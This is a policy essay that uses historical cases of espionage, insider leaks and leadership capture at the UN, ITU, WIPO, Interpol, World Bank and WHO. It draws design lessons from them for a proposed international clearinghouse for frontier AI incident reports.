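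The mission controlled their pay too. Employees handed their whole UN salary to a finance clerk, who gave them back what a diplomat of the same rank earned plus 10 percent. The committee traced the practice to the early 1960s, when the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that recent graduates at international organisations earned three times his salary and were buying Western cars. By the 1980s the practice brought in an estimated $20 million a year, about $26,000 per employee. Employees who depend on their government's mission for their income are poorly placed to refuse its requests.

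The favours were often small. Soviet staff gave their diplomats the interpreters' advance copies of speeches, internal budget figures and early word of what UN officials were planning. The Soviet mission could then intervene while a document was still a draft. A government that learned early of the grade planned for an incident could likewise press the clearinghouse for a milder one before publication.

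The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, also wanted posts in the personnel office. Files there showed who had money trouble, who had quarrelled with a supervisor and who was looking for a job. KGB officers used these files to pick out possible recruits of any nationality. Staff in the right posts could also help an agent into a UN job or block an uncooperative colleague's promotion. At a clearinghouse, records of employees' troubles might be more useful to a recruiter than the technical files, which would probably have the tightest controls.

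According to the committee, about a quarter of the Soviet staff were intelligence officers, and many others helped when asked. This is the report's best-known figure and one of the hardest to check. According to a footnote, US intelligence agencies prepared the report. It rarely gives a source and contains no reply from the UN or the Soviet government. It also mixes serious charges with petty ones, such as the story of a Soviet official who locked Swiss schoolchildren out of a UN building because their mock General Assembly had voted to remove two Soviet seats.

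The report is stronger where it names people. Anatoliy Andreyev, a UN librarian whom it identifies as an intelligence officer, met a civilian employee of the US military at a librarians' conference in 1973. After they had swapped unclassified papers for a year, Andreyev offered money for classified ones. He left the country after a quiet American protest. This is still one government's account, but readers can at least look for evidence against it. The general picture of control is also plausible because it includes many dull administrative details that a propagandist would have had little reason to invent.

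Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat and UN under-secretary-general, defected to the United States in 1978. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, he said that half of the Soviet nationals at the UN in New York and Geneva were intelligence officers or had explicit intelligence tasks. His estimate of half and the committee's estimate of a quarter can both be right, because he counted people with intelligence tasks as well as officers. The two estimates are probably not independent, because American agencies had debriefed Shevchenko at length before they wrote the 1985 report, which cites an unnamed defector. The article also says that he revealed himself to be a KGB officer, but this doesn't fit his memoir, which describes a diplomatic career and a good deal of fear of the KGB.

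Shevchenko, a Soviet citizen, himself passed information to the CIA while he worked at the UN. He is one of the most senior UN officials known to have secretly served an intelligence service. The Cipher Brief's article assumes that Western governments also used the UN as cover for spies, but concedes that documents are hard to find.

The firmest evidence against Soviet staff is a criminal conviction. In May 1978 the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat as they picked up microfilm of American anti-submarine secrets in New Jersey. Their source in the US Navy was working for the FBI. A court convicted both men, who had no diplomatic immunity. A third Soviet citizen at the scene had immunity and faced no penalty. The two employees were after the Navy's secrets rather than the UN's, and their UN jobs gave them a reason to live near New York. A clearinghouse should expect some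 applicants to want the job mainly for its location, particularly if it is based near several frontier labs.

### An intern, a police bureau and a list of names

Dutch intelligence announced in June 2022 that it had stopped a Russian military intelligence officer from starting an internship at the International Criminal Court. Sergey Cherkasov had arrived in the Netherlands that April posing as Viktor Muller Ferreira, a 33-year-old Brazilian. He had spent about a decade building the false identity, which included a master's degree from Johns Hopkins University, and one of his professors there had written him a sincere reference for the court. The Dutch sent him back to Brazil, where a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison for using false documents. Another court later cut the sentence to about five years.

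Cherkasov's conviction in Brazil established that his identity was false. The claim that he worked for Russian military intelligence rests on Dutch and American investigations. Russia says he is a drug trafficker and wants him back, but that doesn't explain very well why he applied for an internship at a war crimes court. The court had just opened an investigation into the war in Ukraine, and an intern with a login might have learned who its witnesses were. Cherkasov never started work there, so nobody can say how much he would have had access to. Like the Russian officers in the car park in The Hague, he was caught by the host country's intelligence service rather than by the organisation he was trying to enter.

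In June 2024 prosecutors in Moldova detained four people over a suspected scheme involving red notices from Interpol, the international police organisation. A red notice asks police forces worldwide to find a wanted person and hold them for extradition. The prosecutors said that wanted people had paid several million dollars in bribes to learn whether a notice named them and to have notices blocked or deleted. Interpol said that it had detected misuse in a small number of cases and tightened its controls. The prosecutors' allegations were unproven when announced, but Interpol's statement supports the central point that somebody had interfered with its notices.

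The Moldovan case suggests that people who are not on an international organisation's payroll can also put its information at risk. Each Interpol member runs a national bureau staffed by its own police officers, who can reach shared systems but answer to their own ministries. A clearinghouse would probably have similar contact points, such as an official in each government who receives its warnings. Background checks on the clearinghouse's own analysts would not stop one of these officials from selling a warning about an unfixed fault.

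Emma Reilly, a human rights lawyer, complained that the UN human rights office made a practice of telling China, when it asked, whether particular activists were going to attend meetings of the Human Rights Council. She became aware of this in 2013 while helping with the meetings, according to the South China Morning Post. Many of the activists had relatives in China, whom the authorities could punish or threaten. Reilly calls the disclosures dangerous favours in *Instrumentalisation of the United Nations by the People's Republic of China (PRC)*, which she submitted to the British Parliament.

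The office conceded part of the charge in a letter of May 2017. It said that it used to confirm names in limited circumstances when there was no security risk, but had not confirmed any since at least 2015 (OHCHR 2017). Radio Free Asia's *Former UN Official Calls For Probe of Rights Body* quotes a UN official who said nobody knew of any harm to participants and that Reilly's claims of a continuing practice were false. Scoop's *Whistleblower Rejects UN Denial That It Handed Names Of Dissidents To China* reproduces a March 2021 briefing in which the UN's spokesman again rejected her account.

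UN Watch, a campaign group that often criticises the UN, describes two conflicting official letters in *UN denial it handed activist names to China contradicted*. In one, the UN says it told governments only whether it had found evidence against the people they complained about. In the other, a Dutch foreign minister says the office had given a list of names. The UN later admitted that it had confirmed names, which fits the Dutch letter better.

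Tribunals have ruled on how the UN treated Reilly as an employee. In 2019 one found that the UN's failure to act on her complaint was unlawful. She says that the UN recognised her in July 2020 as a whistleblower who had suffered retaliation, then dismissed her in November 2021 for speaking out. The UN Dispute Tribunal's *UNDT/2023/123, Reilly* (2023) found that she had contacted governments and the media without permission, so the remaining question was whether she had a lawful justification. The UN Appeals Tribunal (2025) dismissed a separate appeal over the UN's handling of her harassment complaints. The office has admitted that it confirmed some names before 2015. Whether anyone was harmed as a result, and whether the practice continued afterwards, remain in dispute.

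A government could put the same kind of question to a clearinghouse without using a spy. Suppose a Chinese official asks whether a certain American lab has filed a report about last week's outage at a hospital. A "yes" would identify the lab behind a report that the clearinghouse had anonymised. Staff could not safely answer "no" either, because refusing to answer the next question would then amount to a "yes". They would have to refuse every such question, including the harmless ones, and the organisation would have to back them when an important member state complained.

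### Linwei Ding and the files at Google

The best-documented insider case in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the trial evidence in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding was meanwhile discussing a senior job at one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports the prosecutors' claim that an intern used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was promoting his company in China.

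In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

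Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and written that he wanted to help China catch up in computing power, but he applied in late 2023, months after he copied the files. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Judge Chhabria's finding that by the time he applied, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge said there was no sign at trial that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in that government.

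On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge thought it too low for such a systematic theft. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who became an executive at Uber, received a longer sentence for much the same conduct, although he had no Chinese company and no foreign government played a part in his case. According to the Justice Department, he was sentenced in 2020 to 18 months for taking a trade secret from Google's self-driving car programme.

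Ding's case matters for a clearinghouse because it would have to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for frontier labs, where they could earn far more. An analyst who expects to return to a lab after two years has a reason to help that lab in the meantime, much as a seconded diplomat has a reason to please a ministry. The analyst could get a job offer for a single remark about which safety test a competitor's unreleased model had failed, without copying 2,000 pages.

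### How far does nationality predict leaking?

Nobody has published leak rates by nationality for international organisations, so the question has no statistical answer. The known cases are also a skewed sample. Western counterintelligence services publicise Russian and Chinese cases more readily than cases involving their allies, and when a government successfully places a friendly official, there is no case to publicise.

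Nationality was a useful guide to the risk from Soviet staff at the UN because Moscow had selected, paid and supervised nearly all of them. It would have been much less useful for judging a Soviet émigré whom the UN hired directly. It was also a poor guide in several of the cases above. Cherkasov had Brazilian papers, Shevchenko was a Soviet citizen helping Washington, and the KGB used its UN posts partly to recruit people who were not Soviet. It is more useful to ask who chose this person, who pays them, who decides on their next job and who could hurt their family. By those criteria, an American on loan from the Commerce Department would be a concern, while a Chinese researcher who has lived in Canada for 20 years might not be.

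In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme that focused on one country. Critics said it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin, and prosecutors had to drop several cases against academics. The Biden administration ended it in 2022 and said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways, according to The Wire China.

Excluding certain nationalities would also make a clearinghouse worse at its job, because it would lose what the political scientist Michal Parizek calls "soft information", meaning detailed knowledge of a country's society, culture and institutions that an organisation lacks unless it employs people from there. In *International Organisations' Quest for Information*, Parizek examined staffing at the International Monetary Fund, the UN's development and education agencies and the World Health Organization. Rich countries held far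 more posts in total, but the poorest countries, which these organisations mainly serve, held more than their formal quotas would suggest. This excess was largest at the World Health Organization and smallest at the Monetary Fund. Parizek's explanation is that organisations quietly bend their staffing rules to get the knowledge they need.

A clearinghouse would need soft information about labs, such as whether a routine phrase in a Beijing lab's report is an evasion, or whether an alarming one is just a literal translation. An analyst who has worked in Chinese AI would be more likely to notice these things, but may also have former colleagues at the lab and family nearby. Eckhard and Parizek, in *Knowledge and Impartiality?*, describe this dilemma in the field offices of international organisations, where locally hired staff know most about conditions but, according to earlier research, have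 more pronounced conflicts of interest with their home government. The obvious compromise is to have people of different nationalities review each report together, but this is slower and needs more staff.

Parizek argues in *Control, soft information, and the politics of international organizations staffing* (2017) that powerful states seek strong positions in secretariats because they want more control. *Behind closed doors* (2024), which draws on interviews with UN officials, describes how they do this informally, by using their financial contributions as leverage, cultivating networks and grooming candidates through particular schools and institutions. These practices affect who gets access to sensitive information. Neither finding shows that the people hired pass on secrets, and a government that helped someone into a job may want only an official who is receptive to its views.

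### The American loyalty investigations

The most thorough attempt to screen UN staff by nationality was the United States' investigation of its own citizens. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury in New York investigated Americans at the UN for communist sympathies. The grand jury alleged widespread disloyalty but indicted nobody. Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed American employees who had invoked their constitutional right against self-incrimination and declined to answer investigators' questions.

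In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of US citizens who worked for the UN or wanted to. The government sent its findings to the Secretary-General, who was formally free to ignore them, but the UN was based in New York and relied on the United States for about a third of its budget. Article 100 of the UN Charter barred Washington from instructing UN staff, but Washington could now affect whether American staff kept their jobs.

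Twenty-one dismissed employees took their cases to the UN's staff tribunal, and 11 won. The United States objected to paying them compensation of just under $180,000, so the General Assembly asked the World Court whether it could refuse to pay. The court answered in July 1954 that it could not, because the Assembly had created a genuine judicial body and had to honour its judgments. This gave UN staff real protection, but only after they had been dismissed, and mostly as money. Hammarskjöld, Lie's successor, declined to take back the employees the tribunal had wanted reinstated.

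The investigations went on for three decades. In 1984 a US federal appeals court ruled that the loyalty test violated the right to free speech, in a case brought by a doctor who wanted to work for the World Health Organization. When the Senate committee complained a year later about how Moscow chose its nationals for the UN, American courts were still dismantling Washington's own screening of Americans. Both systems gave a government a say over which of its nationals could serve, but they were far from equal, since Washington did not collect its citizens' salaries or direct their daily work.

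If the US and Chinese governments each had to clear their own nationals for work at a clearinghouse, either could remove an analyst whose gradings it disliked and cite security as the reason. It would rarely need to, because analysts who needed their clearance renewed would know what sort of grading might make them lose their jobs. The clearinghouse will need some kind of background checks, and it would be safer if it ran them itself and let the governments supply evidence without deciding the result.

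## Can a leader steer the organisation for a government or a company?

If governments only supply evidence about job applicants, someone at the clearinghouse has to judge it, and for senior posts that would be the head. A head who wanted to favour one government or company could do so through ordinary decisions about whom to hire, what to publish and what to say in public.

### What a head controls

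On paper, the heads of international organisations are fairly weak. According to *Women in Multilateralism 2024* (2024), power lies almost entirely with governing bodies on which each member country has a representative. These bodies approve the budget, set the strategy that staff carry out, and often elect the head.

Governing bodies meet only occasionally and depend on the secretariat for most of their information. Between meetings, the head typically appoints senior staff, prepares the agenda, approves publications, decides whether to open an internal investigation and speaks for the organisation. At a clearinghouse, the head could choose the person who grades incidents, keep a disputed definition off the board's agenda, hold back an annual report until after a summit, decline to investigate a suspected leak, or tell reporters that an escaped model did no harm. ICAO's secretary general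 allegedly rejected advice to investigate her technology team. The best-known argument over a head's public statements concerns the World Health Organization in early 2020.

Powerful members limit the head's freedom to appoint. The UN General Assembly has said that, as a general rule, nobody should succeed a compatriot in a senior post, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*. But French nationals have long led the peacekeeping department, Americans political affairs, Russians counter-terrorism and Britons humanitarian affairs, according to Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). Chinese nationals have led the department of economic and social affairs since 2007. The Secretary-General signs these appointments but can hardly refuse them, because winning a second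 term requires the support of all five permanent members of the Security Council.

Wu Hongbo, who ran the UN's economic and social department from 2012 to 2017, later said on Chinese state television that he had ordered the removal of Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist, from a UN forum in 2017. He also said that Chinese officials at the UN should defend their country's interests. This is unusually good evidence because Wu gave the account himself, and with pride, while in most disputes about leaders outsiders have to infer the motive.

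### Zhao Houlin at the ITU

The longest-running of these disputes concerns the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency in Geneva that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets technical standards for telecommunications. Zhao Houlin, a Chinese engineer, led it from 2015 to 2022. His critics saw him as serving Beijing's interests. The evidence against him looks different when his own actions are separated from those of Chinese companies and ministries.

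Zhao began at the design institute of China's telecommunications ministry and attended ITU meetings as a Chinese delegate, according to ITU's *Houlin Zhao*. He joined the ITU's staff in 1986, served as director of standards from 1999 to 2006, and was deputy head from 2007 to 2014, according to MWC Shanghai. He ran unopposed for the top post in 2014 and 2018 and won nearly every vote both times. When he retired, he had spent 36 years in Geneva, far longer than he had worked for the Chinese government. In November 2023 he became honorary chairman of the China Institute of Communications.

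In April 2019 the United States was urging its allies to keep Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, out of their 5G networks, arguing that China could use its equipment for spying. Zhao told reporters that there was no proof so far and that it was unfair to blacklist the company without any (Miles (2019), in *Huawei allegations driven by politics not evidence*). He suggested letting Huawei bid and charging it if anything wrong was found. *UN's ITU says no evidence Huawei 5G equipment poses security concerns*, in The National, reports that he again said he had seen no evidence, but added that Huawei had to follow all security standards.

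Many people with no link to China agreed with Zhao because the US government had published little evidence of spying. But the American case rested largely on what Chinese law could force Huawei to do later, and waiting for proof of spying doesn't address that risk. Zhao also pointed out that nobody had brought a proposal on 5G security to the ITU's group of security experts, which, as Miles notes, included an official from the US Department of Homeland Security and one from ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker. The Americans could have raised the matter there, but their choice not to shows only that they preferred to argue elsewhere. The ITU had not examined Huawei's equipment, so Zhao was lending the agency's authority to a personal opinion.

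His remark was not binding, and there is little sign that it changed any government's mind. A similar remark by the head of a clearinghouse could do more damage. If the head announced, while analysts were still checking, that there was no proof a certain lab's model had caused an outage, analysts who then found proof would have to contradict their boss to report it.

The "New IP" dispute was about the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the ITU's standards arm to start designing a new network, according to the Internet Society's *Internet Way of Networking* (2020). Huawei also presented its ideas to an ITU focus group on the networks of 2030. Richard Li, a senior Huawei scientist, chaired the group (IDSA's *New Internet Protocol*). In March 2020 the Financial Times reported that China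 was using the ITU to push for a new internet that would give states more control.

The Internet Governance Project's *About That Chinese Reinvention of the Internet* (2020) called this nonsense. It argued that Huawei had produced a long-range white paper rather than a standard, and that even a finished standard would take decades to spread. IPv6, the newer version of the existing rules, was 20 years old and had still not replaced its predecessor. The article was right that no switch was imminent, but it dealt mainly with the white paper. The September 2019 submission went further and proposed a new protocol system and a project across the whole standards arm. The Internet Society objected that such a system would probably produce several networks that could not work with each other. It is not neutral either, because it has close ties to the engineers who maintain the current rules.

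There is no public evidence that Zhao was involved in New IP. Companies and governments submit proposals to the ITU's standards arm, where study groups of members debate them and a separately elected director manages the process. During Zhao's time the director was Chaesub Lee, a South Korean. Huawei's advantage came from sending many people, writing many proposals and having an employee in the chair, and it would have had the same advantage under a Secretary-General from another country. The ITU never adopted New IP as a standard because other members would not support it.

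Zhao's personal role is much clearer in the ITU's links with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of financing infrastructure abroad. Before attending the initiative's first summit in 2017, he told Chinese state television, "We are proud of the Belt and Road Initiative raised by China" (Zhang (2017), in *ITU Chief*). At that summit, the ITU signed an agreement to help countries strengthen their communication networks. Two years later, in China Daily's *ITU vows to join hands with China*, Zhao compared the initiative to an express train and said he hoped other countries would follow China's lead.

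On 24 April 2019 the ITU signed a memorandum with the Export-Import Bank of China on using the initiative to narrow the gap in internet access. ITU's *Mémorandums d'accord ayant des incidences financières ou stratégiques* (2019), a report to the agency's Council under Zhao's name, lists it among four agreements with possible financial or strategic consequences. The other three were with the World Bank, the World Economic Forum and the Global Cyber Alliance, a non-profit. The Council received the list after the agreements were signed and was asked only to take note.

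The ITU wants to connect poor countries, so it had an obvious reason to work with a bank that pays for cables, and other parts of the UN signed similar agreements. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who is Portuguese, also praised the initiative. But the agreement linked the ITU to one government's flagship foreign policy, and the ITU's head could sign first and inform the members later. Of the complaints about Zhao, this one most clearly concerns a power he held. A clearinghouse could require board approval before anyone signs an agreement with a member government or lab.

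### Does an American head raise the same question?

In September 2022 the ITU's members elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who had worked at the agency for almost three decades, as secretary-general. She beat Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy minister who had also worked for Huawei, by 139 votes to 25. President Biden had endorsed her, and many governments saw the election as a choice about how much control states should have over the internet. But Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, so it is hard to say how many members voted for her because of telecommunications policy rather than the war.

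Doreen Bogdan-Martin won a second term as ITU Secretary-General in Doha on 12 November 2026, with 164 of 173 votes (Business News This Week, *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General*, 2026). Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* calls her candidacy "US-sponsored", and Neenan's *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU* (2026) describes her as Washington's preferred candidate. Before joining the ITU she worked for the US Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency. If Zhao's early years in a Chinese ministry count as a warning sign, her time at that agency should too.

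Americans also talk about the post as a national possession. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026), the former US official in charge of handing over Washington's oversight of the internet's address system, writes that the United States "didn't just win the top job" but also secured seats on the ITU's two most powerful governing bodies. She adds that the elections leave democratic nations in control of the leadership, but the new deputy head comes from Bahrain, where the king appoints the government. If a former Chinese official wrote this way about Zhao's election, Western readers would take it as proof of Zhao's loyalties.

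The conduct of the ITU's Secretary-General is better evidence of her fairness than her nationality is. In 2023 and 2024 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board sided with Iran in a complaint against Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, which was operating in Iran without the government's permission. The board is independent of the Secretary-General, so its decisions show the limits of her power more than her fairness. China does not seem to regard her as hostile. A Chinese vice premier received her in Beijing in February 2024 and spoke of the importance of cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier meets with ITU secretary-general* (2024), and nobody stood against her in 2026.

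The ITU can cope with a head from either country partly because it spreads power. Members elect the head, the deputy and the directors of the three technical bureaux separately, so the head cannot dismiss the other four. Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) shows that the United States and China both hold seats on the Council and the board until 2030, while Russia won a seat on neither. Just as importantly, the ITU holds few secrets. A clearinghouse would have Chinese labs' incident reports on its servers, and if its head were American, Beijing would worry about who could open them.

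### Who should guard other people's secrets?

Washington made the same argument about a Chinese candidate in 2020. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) in Geneva receives international patent applications and normally keeps them confidential until 18 months after the inventor first filed, so it holds descriptions of inventions that competitors have not seen. Wang Binying, a Chinese national and one of WIPO's deputy heads, was a leading candidate to become director general. Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to President Trump, wrote in the Financial Times that giving control of the organisation to a representative of China would be a serious mistake because of China's record on intellectual property.

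The United States campaigned hard against Wang, and Chinese diplomats accused it of pressuring other countries. On 4 March 2020 WIPO's coordination committee chose Daren Tang, the head of Singapore's patent office, by 55 votes to 28. The result doesn't show that members accepted the American argument about secrets, because some would have voted for Tang anyway and others may have wanted to please Washington.

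Wang had worked at WIPO for more than 25 years, over ten of them as a deputy head, and nobody publicly produced evidence that she had leaked an application. China also had its own secrets to protect, since in 2019 it overtook the United States as the largest source of international applications. And an American, Arpad Bogsch, had run WIPO from 1973 to 1997, when the system for international applications was getting started.

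The fear was still reasonable, even if it was unfair to Wang. A director general doesn't need to read applications, but chooses the people who manage the database and would probably be among the first to hear of a breach. A suspicious inventor has to consider what a head could do over six years, and past good behaviour offers limited reassurance. WIPO's members could only argue about the candidates. A clearinghouse could avoid some of that argument by giving its head no login for the incident files and sending breach reports to the board and the head at the same time.

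A government can also remove an organisation's leader, as happened at Interpol in 2018. Meng Hongwei was both Interpol's president and a vice-minister of public security in China. In late September he flew from France to China and disappeared, and his wife reported him missing to the French police. On 7 October the Chinese authorities announced that they were investigating him, and Interpol received his resignation the same day. Interpol accepted it although he was in custody, and its secretary general, Jürgen Stock, later said he had no reason to suspect that anyone had forced it. In January 2020 a Chinese court sentenced Meng to 13 and a half years in prison for taking bribes. His wife says the case was political.

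When Meng was elected in 2016, human rights groups warned that China would use him to pursue dissidents, but the known record gives this little support. In February 2018, while Meng was president, Interpol deleted the wanted notice that China had obtained against Dolkun Isa, the activist whom Wu had removed from the UN forum. An Interpol president chairs meetings and has little to do with individual notices, which the secretariat handles under the secretary general.

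Meng's detention shows a different weakness. The officials who questioned him could obtain whatever he had learned at Interpol, and he had no way to refuse them. A clearinghouse head could be just as exposed while visiting family. Giving the head no access to the files would help here too, because a detained head could not reveal their contents. The board should also treat a resignation sent from custody as invalid until it has spoken to the person somewhere safe.

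### Pressure on findings and closeness to industry

The World Bank's trouble with China involved leaders who were not Chinese. Its annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about their rank. In September 2021 the Bank published an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale into irregularities in the data. The investigators found that China had fallen from 78th place the year before to 85th in the draft of the report published in 2017. After staff changed several inputs, China ranked 78th again.

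At the time, the Bank was negotiating an increase in its capital, for which it needed China's support, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about the ranking. The investigators said that Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's Bulgarian chief executive at the time, and aides to its American president, Jim Yong Kim, had put pressure on the team. Georgieva, who had become head of the International Monetary Fund by the time the inquiry appeared, denied pressuring anyone and rejected its account of her role. The Fund's board reviewed the matter and said in October 2021 that the inquiry had not conclusively shown she had acted improperly, and she kept her job. The Bank stopped publishing the report that contained the ranking.

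The two inquiries disagreed about Georgieva's responsibility, but nobody seriously disputes that staff altered China's data after the draft. Staff could defend each change as a judgement about method, which makes this kind of steering hard to prove. A clearinghouse's incident grades are also judgements. Suppose its draft annual report showed Chinese labs with the most serious incidents in a year when it was asking Beijing to renew its funding. The head might ask analysts to re-examine three borderline Chinese cases, and might sincerely believe they needed it. If the clearinghouse kept every draft grade and recorded who asked for each change and why, an auditor could at least see that the American cases had not been re-examined.

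Private companies can also form close ties with an organisation's leader. The International Seabed Authority in Jamaica, which regulates mining of the seabed under the high seas, holds information similar to what a clearinghouse would hold. A company from a rich country that wants to explore must survey enough seabed for two mining operations, and the authority reserves one of the two areas, with its data, for developing countries. In August 2022 the New York Times reported, from internal documents, that authority officials had given executives of a Canadian mining venture data on some of the most valuable reserved areas, beginning in 2007. The venture later became The Metals Company, which gained access to such areas through small Pacific states that sponsored it.

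The authority denied wrongdoing and said it had followed its rules, and the company said it had obtained the data legally. Part of the disagreement is about when a company may see the data, because the authority holds it for developing countries, which usually need a private partner to do the mining. The first transfers took place a decade before Michael Lodge, the British lawyer who drew most of the criticism, became secretary-general in 2017. Critics accused Lodge of being too close to the industry, partly because he had appeared in a promotional video for the Canadian company, but he rejected the charge. In August 2024 the members replaced him with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, by 79 votes to 34.

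Whatever the lawyers conclude, other mining companies now have to wonder what happens to the surveys they submit. This did not require bribery, because a regulator that has nothing to regulate until mining starts will tend to want success for whichever company is keenest to mine. A clearinghouse may similarly come to depend on whichever lab files the most detailed reports and responds fastest.

### Do leaders favour their own countries?

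Like the known insiders, these leaders are a skewed sample, but political scientists have also studied 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022. They compared countries that had a national as head or deputy head of an agency with countries that did not. Having one raised the annual growth rate of a country's professional staff at that agency by about 4 percentage points. From this effect alone, a country with 100 such staff would have about 104 after one year and about 120 after five.

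The effect did not extend to support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally. The number of staff from the leader's country had not been rising unusually fast before the leader arrived, which makes it less likely that the country's growing influence explains both the top post and the extra jobs. Governments also gave more voluntary funding to agencies that their nationals led, which accounted for some of the extra posts. After 2010 the effect weakened for rich countries and became clearer for developing ones, a group that includes China. The researchers could not tell whether the additional staff did anything for their governments.

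Economists have also counted who held the roughly 80 most senior posts in the UN Secretariat each year from 1947 to 2007. Americans held more than 30 percent in the early years, and their share declined until about 1980. China averaged 1 percent over the whole period, while Sweden, with 0.1 percent of the world's population, held 4.3 percent. Countries that invested in diplomacy did better. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts tended to rise by 0.6 to 0.7 points.

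These figures end before China's most successful years. By 2020 Chinese nationals led four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies, including the ITU. However, in 2007 Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand held 47 percent of senior Secretariat posts but had 12 percent of the world's population. Some of the alarm about Chinese leaders is therefore a reaction to a newcomer doing what other countries had done for decades.

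Counting posts does not show whether officials use them to favour their countries. The best evidence comes from the European Union, where each commissioner swears to be independent of national governments. The economists Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider found that when a country's national was commissioner for agriculture, its share of the whole EU budget rose by about one percentage point, worth some €850 million a year. The effect was large despite the oath, but agriculture commissioners oversaw an unusually large fund, so the bias may be smaller in organisations whose heads have less money to allocate.

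In an organisation of 40 people, a 4 percent rise in the number of the head's compatriots would be less than one person a year. The head's influence would come through one or two appointments, above all the person in charge of grading. Requiring that person to come from a different country than the head would do more to limit this influence than a quota for the whole staff. The board could also use Gehring and Schneider's method to check whether incidents from the head's home country received milder grades after the head took office. But with perhaps a dozen serious incidents a year, the head's term would probably end before there was enough data to distinguish bias from chance.

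## What does the WHO's conduct during COVID-19 show about dependence on a member state?

An organisation can also favour a government even when its leaders come from elsewhere. The best-known accusation concerns the World Health Organization (WHO) and China. In January 2020 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former Ethiopian health and foreign minister, praised China's openness about a new coronavirus while Chinese authorities were withholding information his staff needed. Critics concluded that Beijing had captured him. His defenders reply that praising China was the only way the WHO could keep receiving data. A clearinghouse would depend on labs for information much as the WHO depended on China, so it matters which explanation is right.

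### January and February 2020

On 30 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, and both leaked within minutes. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by the WHO's members, found that the WHO learned of the outbreak the next day in three ways. ProMED, a mailing list for disease outbreaks, carried a translated news story about the notices. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed the WHO for information. The WHO's office in China noticed a bulletin on the Wuhan commission's website.

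None of these was a message from the Chinese government to the WHO. The International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting outbreaks, require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may become an international emergency. In its first published timeline, the WHO (2020) wrote that Wuhan "reported" the cases, without saying to whom. In a later version, it made clear that its own office had raised the alert (Medical Xpress, 2020).

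According to its later chronology (2020), the WHO asked China for details on 1 January and again on 2 January, and received the first information on 3 January. On 5 January it alerted all its member governments. The Independent Panel considers this part of the response fast. The problems came later, when the WHO needed to know how the virus spread.

The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the virus's genome by 2 January, and two more government laboratories by 5 January. The Los Angeles Times article *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) reports that China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. The commission later said it wanted to prevent an accidental release and make sure the results were consistent. On 11 January a Shanghai team led by Zhang Yongzhen published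 its own sequence without waiting, and the government laboratories quickly followed. The next day the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification", although it is not clear that this was a punishment.

The official case count was also unhelpful. The US Congressional Research Service's chronology *COVID-19 and China* says that Wuhan reported 59 cases on 5 January, cut the number to 41 on 11 January and kept it there until 16 January. The city issued no updates from 6 to 10 January, during a political meeting.

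*China delayed releasing coronavirus info, frustrating WHO* (FOX 13 Seattle, 2020) carries an Associated Press report on recordings of internal WHO meetings in January 2020. In the week of 6 January, the epidemiologist Maria Van Kerkhove said the WHO was working from "very minimal information". Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, complained that Chinese officials were giving the organisation news 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. The same week, Michael Ryan, the head of emergencies, told colleagues to press China harder. He said this would not happen in Congo, where the WHO had been fighting Ebola.

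The agency withheld the recordings to protect its sources, and the WHO declined to answer questions without them. Whoever leaked the recordings chose which meetings to leak and may have wanted the staff to look good. But the remarks are specific, come from named officials, and fit other accounts of the delays.

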